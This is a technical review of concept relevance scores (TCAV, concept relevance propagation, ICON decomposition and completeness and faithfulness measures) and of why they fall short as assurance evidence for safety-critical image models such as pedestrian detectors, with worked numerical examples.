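# Limits of Concept Relevance Scores as Assurance Evidence: Cost, Model Compatibility and Missing Thresholds

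## How concept relevance scores are computed and why safety assessors want them

A concept relevance score measures how much a property that people can name and recognise, such as "stripes" or "a pedestrian's legs", contributes to a neural network's output. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make learned models intelligible to people, devised these scores to debug image classifiers and uncover biases in them. Safety assessors would like to put them to a more demanding use, as evidence that a network that brakes a car or grades a retinal scan has learned what its specification requires. The two main families are testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which tracks how a class output changes when an internal state moves in the direction of a concept, and concept relevance propagation (CRP), which divides an output value among the internal units that produced it.

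### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's activation is the vector it produces for a given input. In convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, the activation has a spatial layout. The layer applies each of its filters (small learned pattern detectors) at every position of the image, and the outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels produces 100,352 numbers per image. These numbers have no labels, because the designers choose only the number of channels and training determines what each one responds to.

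Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines a concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language, and considers only those that an annotator could attach as an extra label to an input or a patch of it. Her list covers whole scenes ("rainy"), objects and their parts ("person", "leg"), materials, textures and colours. She is mainly interested in concepts that the network does not output, such as body parts in a pedestrian detector. The detector reports only whether it has found a pedestrian, and an assessor wants to know whether legs and heads contributed to that result.

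*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) quotes a rival definition from an earlier survey, under which a property is a concept only if it is important for the model's decision. This definition is awkward for assurance work because an assessor must be able to report that a detector does not rely on legs, and legs would then not count as a concept.

### From example images to a TCAV score

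*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for probing a trained network without retraining or modifying it. The analyst first chooses a concept $C$ and collects a positive set of inputs, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set, usually random photographs. The examples need not be numerous or come from the network's training data. One of the paper's tests used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

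The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer $l$ and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier defines a flat boundary in that layer's activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

The accuracy of this classifier on held-out examples already carries some information, because high accuracy means that a simple rule can read the concept off the layer. Kim and colleagues found high accuracy for colours throughout the network, while the accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. Whether the concept affects the output is a separate matter, and for that TCAV needs a derivative. Cut the network at layer $l$ into two halves: $f_l$ maps an input $x$ to its activation, and $h_{l,k}$ maps the activation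 to the logit of class $k$, the raw class value before the network converts it into a probability. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at input $x$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the logit rises or falls as the activation moves a tiny step along the CAV. Software computes this rate using the right-hand side. The gradient gives the logit's rate of change for each unit in the layer, and the dot product with the CAV combines those rates into one number for the concept's direction. Saliency maps, an older tool that colours each pixel by its influence on the output, use the same kind of derivative, but taken with respect to pixels.

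The last step goes from single inputs to the class. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs with label $k$, the TCAV score is the fraction of them with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class "zebra" has five images.

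| Image | Gradient | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.20 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.30 + 0.80 | 0.50 | yes |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 + 0 | 0.06 | yes |
| 5 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.60 + 0.16 | −0.44 | no |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. Image 4, with a sensitivity of 0.06, counts as much as image 1, with a sensitivity of 1.0. Had the gradient for image 4 been (−0.1, 0), its sensitivity would have been −0.06 and the score would have dropped to 0.6, even though the average sensitivity would have fallen only from 0.264 to 0.24. Dividing all five gradients by a thousand, however, would leave the score at 0.8. A TCAV score measures how widespread a positive influence is within a class, but not how strong it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this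 and note that an analyst could use a metric that takes magnitudes into account.

By convention, a score near 1 means that a concept's influence is mostly positive, a score near 0.5 that it is neutral, and a score near 0 that it is mostly negative. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) restates this convention and points out an exception. Because the formula counts only sensitivities above zero, a concept with no effect on any image scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the output every time. An assessor who gets 0 for "legs" cannot tell from the score alone whether the detector ignores legs or treats them as evidence against a pedestrian.

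The negative set needs to be chosen as carefully as the positive one. Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV against many random sets and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5. In many of their experiments they also replace the random photographs with examples of competing concepts, so that the CAV for "striped" points away from dotted and meshed textures. A high score for zebras then means that moving from dots and mesh towards stripes raises the zebra logit. An analyst who chose different competing concepts could get a different score from the same network.

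Kim and colleagues tested whether the score tracks what a network relies on, using a setup in which they could approximate the right answer. They took images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each one, and trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different probability that the caption was wrong. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured accuracy on images without captions, where a network that relied on the picture should still do well.

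For cabs, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the picture concept stayed high in every network. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that the score increases with a network's reliance on a concept, at least for concepts as different as a vegetable and a printed word. It is much weaker evidence about what specific values mean, since four networks and a few classes are too few to establish how much reliance a score of 0.7 represents.

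### Dividing an output among its causes

CRP starts at the other end, with an output the network has already produced. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed to explain single classifications. The idea is to treat the output $f(x)$ as a quantity to be shared out. All of it begins at the output unit. A backward pass then distributes it over the units of the layer below, from there over the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. Each unit's share is its relevance, $R$. The central requirement is conservation, meaning that every layer's relevances add up to the same total:

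$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i} R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_{d} R_d^{(1)} .$$

The usual rule for the sharing is proportional. During the forward pass unit $i$, with activation $a_i$, sends the contribution $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ through the weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. In the backward pass unit $i$ receives the same proportion of unit $j$'s relevance, and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds:

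$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j ,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} .$$

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 4, and three units in the layer below contributed 3, 2 and −1 to it. These contributions are the units' relevances, and the negative value means the third unit is evidence against "dog".

Conservation does not guarantee correctness. Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition which adds up need not be unique or meaningful. Their counterexample for a linear classifier divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the dog example this gives 2, 1.33 and 0.67. The total is still 4, but the unit that counted against "dog" now appears to support it. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, which leaves the choice of rule to the analyst.

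The proportional rule is also numerically unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit has relevance 2 and its inputs contributed 5 and −4.9, the contributions sum to only 0.1, so the rule assigns relevances of 100 and −98. These add up to 2, but they are poor measures of importance. Practitioners therefore add a small constant ε, with the sign of the sum, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, uses this ε-rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layers near the output. With that value, the two relevances shrink to about 9.1 and −8.9. They now sum to 0.18 instead of 2, so ε has absorbed most of the relevance. The rule without ε conserves relevance exactly, but the versions used in practice may do so only roughly.

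Ordinary LRP ends in one heatmap over the pixels, in which the contributions of fur, eyes and background all lie on top of each other. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate them with a mask. The analyst picks the units of a layer that stand for a concept, the set $\theta_l$, and during the backward pass the software sets the relevance of every other unit in that layer to zero. Only the chosen units pass relevance further down:

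$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta\cup\theta_l)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\sum_{c\in\theta_l}\delta_{jc}\,R_j(x\mid\theta) .$$

Here $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions to unit $j$, $\theta$ contains the conditions already applied in higher layers (at a minimum, the class to explain), and $\delta_{jc}$ equals 1 if unit $j$ is the chosen unit $c$ and 0 otherwise. If the first of the three units in the dog example stands for "fur", masking the other two passes only its relevance of 3 to the layer below. The resulting heatmap shows where in the image the fur is. Its sum, 3 out of a logit of 4, is the relevance of "fur" for this prediction. If relevance is exactly conserved, this sum is the same in every lower layer.

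All of this depends on knowing which units stand for fur. Achtibat and colleagues work mostly with single channels of convolutional networks and assume, for simplicity, that each channel corresponds to exactly one concept. Software retrieves the images for which a channel had the highest relevance, and a person then names the concept by deciding what the images have in common, such as "black eyes" or "a red spot". Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that these names reflect their own subjective understanding of the examples.

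Their own results show the limits of assuming that each channel encodes one concept. One filter in a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, responded to white lettering, and the network used it to recognise safes, mops and can openers because many pictures in those classes carry a watermark. The network also used this filter to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Several channels can also represent one concept. They found a cluster of channels that all responded to buttons and keys, and the network used the differences between them to distinguish laptops from remote controls. The mathematics allows a set $\theta_l$ of many channels, but somebody has to justify the choice of set, and the relevance of "buttons" will depend on which channels that person included.

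In TCAV, the analyst first defines a concept through examples and then looks for a direction that matches it, whereas in CRP the channel is given and a person names it afterwards. A TCAV score describes a whole class and lies between 0 and 1, whereas a CRP relevance describes one prediction, is in the units of the logit, can be negative and has no fixed maximum. An analyst who wants to use CRP relevances to describe a class therefore has to decide how to aggregate and normalise them.

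### Assurance cases and the gap they face

Regulators and certification bodies in safety-critical industries usually expect test results to come with an argument that the system is safe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a study of driving models that follow user instructions, defines an assurance case as a structured and auditable body of argument, backed by evidence, that a system correctly meets requirements such as safety or security. The top-level claim takes a form like "this system is acceptably safe for this use". Engineers break it down into narrower claims until a test report, an analysis or a proof can support each one, and an independent assessor then looks for weak steps in the argument.

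Established templates exist for doing this with machine learning. The best known is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes it as a process, with accompanying argument patterns, for building assurance into each stage of a learned component's development and generating evidence along the way. Earlier work applied safety arguments to detecting pedestrians at crossings.

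In conventional software, a reviewer can find the code that implements a given requirement, but a learned model has no such code. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists the lack of a well-defined specification among the new problems that machine learning brings to dependable systems. According to the paper, developers obtain the behaviour from examples rather than coding it, so the limits within which the model works are hard to determine and formal guarantees are unattainable.

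Suppose a car must detect pedestrians, including those partly hidden behind parked vehicles. The people who wrote that requirement had human bodies in mind, and knew that only a head or a leg might be visible. Developers can give the network images with boxes drawn around pedestrians, then measure how many boxes it misses. Neither the boxes nor the miss rate establishes which properties of the pixels the network responds to. If most pedestrians in the data stand on zebra crossings, a detector that relies on painted stripes may miss very few pedestrians in test images from the same source, but fail when somebody steps out between two parked cars. Similarly, in the caption experiment, accuracy on correctly captioned pictures could not by itself have distinguished a network that recognised cucumbers from one that recognised the word.

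Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, propose an argument template that covers this problem. ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and Schwalbe and Schels, then at the automotive supplier Continental, hold that the methods it recommends are insufficient for neural networks. To support the claim that systematic faults are improbable, their template requires that the network perform safely on a representative test set, be robust against small changes to its input, and use correct concepts and relations. They divide the third requirement into two goals, that the network uses the essential concepts and that it reasons with them sensibly. Their example is a classifier of speed limit signs, which has to be able to detect and distinguish digits.

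The argument for including that third line is that the space of possible images is too complex for testing alone to be sufficient. Engineers already had qualitative ways to look inside a network, such as visualising what a unit responds to. Schwalbe and Schels found no quantitative method for the goal "the network uses essential concepts", so they propose concept analysis.

### Why a concept score looks like the missing evidence

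Safety assessors want TCAV scores and CRP relevances because they connect a concept people can name to a network's output, which labels and error rates do not. If a requirement mentions legs, the assessor can collect pictures of legs and obtain a score for how the "pedestrian" output responds to them. The score is computed from the finished model, so nobody has to redesign or retrain it. It can cover a whole class, whereas an assessor with saliency maps would have to inspect images one by one. It also suits an assurance case, in which each of the lowest claims needs evidence that another party can check. Schwalbe goes further and argues that the safety assessment of such networks requires interpretable access to their internal representations, because only then can an auditor check the network against prior knowledge such as "eyes usually belong to a movable object".

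Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (absent) to level 4 (most severe). At level 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more advanced stage also scored fairly high. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. An error rate would also have revealed the over-grading, but the concept score added a plausible reason for it that a doctor could assess.

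People also seem to reach better judgements with concept-level explanations than with heatmaps alone. In the experiment with captions, Kim and colleagues asked 50 online workers to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Achtibat and colleagues ran a comparable study with two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants who saw CRP explanations recognised the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the cases where it did not. The next best method, a heatmap technique called Grad-CAM, reached 75% and 53%. These figures are encouraging for CRP, but more than a quarter of the judgements on the classifier that did not rely on the border were false alarms. Participants also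 knew to look for the border, whereas an assessor usually has to work out which spurious cue a network might have picked up.

Concept relevance scores are a promising debugging tool, but the data and computation they require, their limited compatibility with models and the lack of thresholds are obstacles to using them as assurance evidence. A single TCAV result covers one concept, one class and one layer, and requires example images, repeated classifier fits and a gradient for every image in the class. An assurance case would need such results for every essential concept, and again after each retraining, on models far larger than the image classifiers used to develop the methods.

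Compatibility depends on the model's architecture. Achtibat and colleagues describe CRP as applicable to almost any model, but its convenient practice of treating channels as concepts comes from convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues observe that nearly all methods for locating a concept within an image depend on units that correspond to fixed positions in the input. They note that vision transformers, a newer type of image model, break this correspondence.

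The lack of thresholds is the obstacle closest to the assurance argument, and it already arises in the experiment by Schwalbe and Schels. Their traffic sign classifier had an accuracy of 98.2%. When they searched one of its layers for the digit "3", the best of their training set-ups located the digit with an average overlap of 0.47 between predicted and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match. That figure measures whether the layer encodes the digit, which is a weaker property than using it, but a TCAV score of 0.8 or a relevance of 3 would also lack a threshold. The template includes the goal that the network uses essential concepts, but gives no value at which an assessor may consider that goal met.

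## What it could mean that a model has adequately learned a concept

To put a concept relevance score into an assurance case, an assessor has to attach it to a claim. For a pedestrian detector and the concept "legs", the argument would have four steps:

1. Safe detection requires that the detector has learned the concept "legs".
2. The concept relevance score measures whether it has.
3. The score is high enough.
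4. Therefore the detector has learned "legs" adequately.

The conclusion follows only if "learned" means the same thing throughout. Premise 1 comes from the requirement to detect partly hidden people. A camera may catch only their legs, so the detector has to respond to legs. A score can measure something weaker, such as whether one layer's activations differ between images with and without legs. Each premise would then be true in its own sense of "learned", but the conclusion would not follow.

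Premise 1 is debatable, because a detector could perhaps recognise half-hidden people by their clothing or outline without representing legs as such. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the term "semantic gap" for the discrepancy between a system's intended and its specified functionality, and treats it as a fundamental challenge in assuring AI-based systems. A list of required concepts may narrow that gap, but the list is itself a specification and may omit something necessary or include something unnecessary. Premise 2 is about what the scores measure, which researchers can test by experiment. Premise 3 assumes an acceptance threshold, but assessors have not agreed on one.

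### The place of the score in a safety argument

The template by Schwalbe and Schels shows where such a score would go. They draw it in goal structuring notation, a diagram that links goals to sub-goals and finally to evidence. The relevant branch starts with the goal that the system is acceptably safe and goes through every hazard and every network fault that could lead to one. It ends with the goal that the network uses essential concepts, for which concept analysis supplies the evidence. A parallel branch covers the safety mechanisms that prevent, detect or mitigate the remaining faults.

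Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) sketched a precursor of this idea for automotive software in a thesis proposal, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*. They wanted to identify named concepts inside a network, or force the network to produce them as intermediate outputs, so that engineers could write verifiable requirements in terms of those concepts. Schwalbe and Schels give examples of such rules, including "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".

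The template includes a concept score but does not specify which one to use. Schwalbe and Schels name several candidates, including the quality of the best direction for a concept in a layer and the derivative of the output along that direction. Only the derivative bears on whether the network uses the concept. They move from observing that networks embed concepts to stating that networks use them, without a separate argument, and their traffic sign experiment measures only embedding. An assessor who cited that result to support the claim "the network uses essential concepts" would only have evidence that the network embeds them.

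"Learned" could mean at least five things. A layer may encode legs, the output may depend on them, or the network may locate them correctly. Legs and other named concepts may together be enough to recover the output, or an explanation built from these concepts may be faithful to the computation the network performs.

### Encoded and used

Researchers usually measure encoding by the held-out accuracy of the linear classifier that yields the CAV. They call this classifier a linear probe when they are interested only in its accuracy. The classifier can easily reach high accuracy in early layers, because their activations still carry much of what is visible in the image, whether or not later layers need it.

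*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments showing that a network can encode a concept without using it. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes recover concepts with high accuracy even when the concepts are irrelevant to the network's task. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a network's internal representation and found that the predictions often stayed the same. A probe could therefore find legs with 95% accuracy even if the detector ignores them.

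TCAV sensitivities and CRP relevances are supposed to close this gap, since both involve the output. But a sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny step in one direction. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) object in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that the TCAV score assumes a first-order relationship between concept and output and may miss concepts that act in combination. Their example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present.

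Suppose a model's output is $a+b-2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the respective concept is present and 0 when it is absent. This smooth function agrees with XOR at these values, so the class of images with output 1 consists of those with only $a$ and those with only $b$. The output's rate of change with respect to $a$ is $1-2b$, which is +1 for the first kind and −1 for the second. If both kinds are equally common, half of the sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5, which by convention means the concept is neutral. Yet adding or removing $a$ would flip the output for every image in the class.

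### How a score absorbs the influence of correlated concepts

TCAV can also indicate that a model uses a concept when it doesn't. Suppose a layer has one unit that outputs 1 when a head is visible and another that outputs 1 when legs are visible. The pedestrian logit is 5 times the output of the head unit, so legs don't affect it. An analyst collects 40 pictures with legs, 30 of which also show a head, and 40 street scenes without people. A simple way to obtain a CAV is to subtract the average activation for the street scenes from the average for the pictures with legs. These averages are (0, 0) and (0.75, 1), and scaling the difference to length 1 gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the logit is (5, 0) for every image, so every sensitivity is 3 and the TCAV score for "legs" is 1.

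If the analyst had cropped all 40 positive pictures at the waist, the CAV would have been (0, 1), and every sensitivity and the TCAV score would have been 0. The same detector can therefore get the highest or lowest possible score for "legs", depending on which photographs the analyst uses.

Real data have this problem too. Rane and colleagues describe a study by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers moved a generative model's activations along the "necktie" direction, the faces it generated also gained facial hair such as moustaches.

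CRP would assign the legs unit in the toy detector a relevance of 0, because no weight connects it to the output. Correlation can still affect how a person names the units. The images in which the head unit was most relevant would mostly show whole pedestrians, so someone naming the unit from those images could plausibly label it "person" or even "legs".

### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues trace these errors to scoring concepts one at a time. The same mistake occurs in regression, where leaving out a relevant variable inflates the coefficients of variables that correlate with it. Their ICON decomposition, published in August 2026, scores all concepts jointly. It measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations across inputs each concept explains, given the others.

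The method needs an auditing dataset, a set of held-out inputs with annotations for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. Partial least squares, a technique for large sets of correlated variables, then searches for a weighted mix of concepts and a weighted mix of the layer's units that vary together as strongly as possible. The software subtracts what this pair accounts for and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between concepts and activations. The last step divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts, so that at every layer $l$

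$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma_l^2=1 .$$

$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share that concept $c_k$ explains, counting the outcome as a concept, and $\sigma_l^2$ is the share that none of the concepts explains.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide variance that two concepts share, so they use a convention. It assigns the concept with the largest weight in a mix all the variance that concept can explain, and assigns weaker concepts only what they add. If heads and legs could each explain the same 20% of the variance and heads had the larger weight, the convention would assign the 20% to heads and almost nothing to legs.

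Rane and colleagues tested ICON on synthetic images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance by intervening in the process that generates the images. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though many correlated with one of the 15. For each of 90 trained networks, they gave ICON and seven other methods the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts. On a scale from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. At the output, a classical regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

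The methods differed more sharply on irrelevant concepts. As the correlation of these concepts with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, their importance scores grew 8- to 12-fold under linear probes but at most 1.2-fold under ICON. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the overall error figures are somewhat unfair to probes and TCAV, whose scores are not shares of variance.

Their experiment with skin-cancer classifiers comes closer to an assessor's situation. They inserted the outline of a microscope lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images and trained ten networks, one of which never saw a lens. They then audited that network repeatedly, changing only the audit images, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's share climbed to as much as 12%, and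 the scores from both TCAV variants stayed high and fluctuated.

A timestamp that appeared in no training set produced a similar result. ICON stayed below 1%, while the standard TCAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% across auditing datasets. Other researchers had already reported this instability.

ICON's shares are comparable across layers, so Rane and colleagues could also track the lens concept through a network's layers. Early layers encoded the lens both in the clean network and in one trained with lenses in 40% of the melanoma images. The clean network filtered it out before the output, while the other carried it through to the logits. This is their paper's most direct demonstration of a concept that one network only encodes and another uses.

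Across the ten networks, the lens's share in the logits rose from about 0 to 43%, while the accuracy the networks owed to the lens rose only to 7 percentage points. ICON ranked the networks sensibly, but its percentages cannot be read as effects on performance. They are also shares of only the variance that the listed concepts and classes explain together. Rane and colleagues report the unexplained variance for two networks, and it was about 80% or more in the hidden layers.

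Nobody knows the true importance of each concept for networks trained on brain scans, so ICON's scores there needed independent confirmation. According to ICON, a network that identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy relied mainly on sex. Retraining it on data in which sex did not correlate with drinking lowered its accuracy to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a network that estimates a person's age, ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age itself and under 1% to a few other concepts combined. The linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test found no significant dependence of the prediction on employment status once age and seven other concepts were known. The test did find a significant dependence on three other concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

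This is good evidence that ICON produces fewer false alarms when an analyst looks for shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in the world. However, its convention for shared variance makes it harder to show that a network relies on a required concept. Legs correlate strongly with the outcome "pedestrian", as any essential concept should. Because the same variance can be attributed to the outcome, a detector that does use legs could still receive a low ICON value for them.

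A low value does not prove that a concept is absent either, because ICON detects only linear relationships and a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly may score too low. Rane and colleagues also stress that the method is observational, leave open when its results can be interpreted causally, and recommend targeted follow-up tests. ICON seems better suited to supporting the claim "this detector does not depend on painted stripes" than the claim "this detector depends on legs".

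### Located correctly

If people have outlined the legs in a set of test images, an assessor can compare these masks with the regions where the layer responds to "legs". Schwalbe and Schels use intersection over union, summed over the whole test set. Apart from a small smoothing term, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap M_{gt}(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup M_{gt}(x)|},$$

where $M(x)$ is the predicted region in image $x$ and $M_{gt}(x)$ the labelled one. If both cover 100 pixels and share 60, the union has 140 pixels and the value is 0.43.

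In their traffic sign classifier, a linear detector could recognise a concept well but locate it poorly. The detector for the digit "3" distinguished image windows with the digit from windows without it in 91% of cases, on average, but after further training to locate the digit in whole images, its overlap was only 0.47 at best. The overlap also depended heavily on how the detector was trained. With the same objective but without the window classifier as a starting point, it was 0.09, and other set-ups without that starting point gave values as low as 0.01. The traffic sign network was the same in all these runs, so a poor overlap can be due to the detector rather than the network, and the best value found is at most a lower bound on what the layer contains.

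Location also doesn't show whether the model uses a concept, because the calculation doesn't involve the output. A detector could outline every leg precisely and then give the result zero weight. Conversely, a concept can influence the output but have the wrong name. Moving along the "legs" direction may reliably raise the pedestrian logit, while a CRP heatmap for the units involved highlights the painted stripes below the feet. Comparing relevance with labelled masks would expose this, so the two measurements are more informative together than either is alone.

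### Sufficient together with other concepts

Premise 1 is about legs, but an assurance case would list several essential concepts and might want to claim that the list covers what the detector relies on. Ten concepts with high TCAV scores do not establish this, as Yeh and colleagues point out, because the scores do not reveal how much of the prediction the ten account for together. Their completeness score measures it as

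$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}\big(g(v_c(x))\big)\big]-a_r}{\Pr\big[y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r} .$$

The entries of $v_c(x)$ measure how closely the activation for input $x$ matches each of the concept vectors $c_1$ to $c_m$. The function $g$ approximates the activation from these values alone, and $h$, the rest of the original network, turns the result into a prediction. The numerator is the accuracy achieved with the best possible $g$ minus $a_r$, the accuracy of random guessing. The denominator is the accuracy of the full model $f$ minus $a_r$. If a detector has an accuracy of 95%, random guessing 50%, and the best reconstruction from the concepts "head", "torso" and "legs" 86%, the completeness score is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.8.

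Yeh and colleagues use XOR again to show how suddenly this score can change. If the output is the XOR of $m$ independent concepts, each present half the time, all $m$ together have a completeness of 1. Any $m-1$ of them have a completeness of 0, because without the last concept the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An assessor who overlooked a single concept could therefore have a list of correct, relevant concepts with a completeness of 0.

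A set of concepts can have high completeness even if the model does not use them. If heads and legs always appear together in the test data, the concept "legs" alone may be enough to recover every decision of a detector that uses only heads. The score also measures agreement with the correct label, so a set of concepts can score well without reproducing the model's mistakes, which a safety assessor most wants to understand.

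Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, put the relation between sufficiency and the model's own computation into a chain of inequalities:

$$\text{model completeness error}\;\le\;\text{fidelity error}\;\le\;L_g\cdot\text{reconstruction error}.$$

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between an activation and its rebuilt version. The fidelity error is the typical difference between the model's output and the output that its remaining layers compute from the rebuilt activation. The factor $L_g$ limits how much those layers can amplify a difference. The model completeness error is the smallest error that any admissible function could achieve when predicting the model's output from the concepts. An accurate reconstruction therefore guarantees that the concepts are sufficient for the inputs in question.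 The converse does not hold, because some function may recover the output from the concepts even though the network computes it differently.

### Faithful to the model's computation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. Many researchers have tested faithfulness by deleting the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) adapts several such tests from pixel heatmaps to concepts and proves that some importance scoring methods are optimal under them at the penultimate layer.

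Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. Setting a concept's value to zero may not remove the concept completely and may disturb others. It can also produce activations unlike any that occur with real inputs, and the network's behaviour on these is unpredictable. On this view, an importance score can be optimal under a deletion test and still misrepresent the model.

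The alternative is a surrogate, a second model that computes the output from the explanation. If its outputs match the network's, the explanation counts as faithful. Kumar and Ahuja argue that existing surrogates are too powerful, so some of the match credited to the explanation comes from the surrogate's own computation. One example is the function $g$ in the completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues implemented as a small neural network with 500 hidden units. A person who reads "head, torso, legs" cannot do that computation mentally or learn from the explanation how the concepts lead to the decision.

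Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), allows only a weighted sum. For class $i$ the surrogate's output is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,P(h;V_i)_k ,$$

where $P(h;V_i)_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the final-layer activation $h$, $V_i$ contains the concept vectors for the class, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the explanation assigns to concept $k$. There is nothing to train. SURF then compares the outputs for all classes, both as logits and as probabilities. The probability error is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

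Kumar and Ahuja tested which measures can be trusted by constructing explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The final layer of a classifier multiplies the activation by a weight vector for each class, so these vectors make a perfect explanation if their directions serve as concepts and their lengths as importances. For example, a class with weights (3, 4) has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the importance 5. The activation (2, 1) contains 2 units of that concept, and multiplying this by the importance gives the logit, 10. Kumar and Ahuja then randomised the importances, and then the directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

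They compared SURF with the surrogate of Yeh and colleagues and with one from ICE, which discovers concepts by factorising activations. The table gives the percentage of images for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the probability error.

| Explanation under test | Surrogate of Yeh and colleagues | ICE surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
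| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

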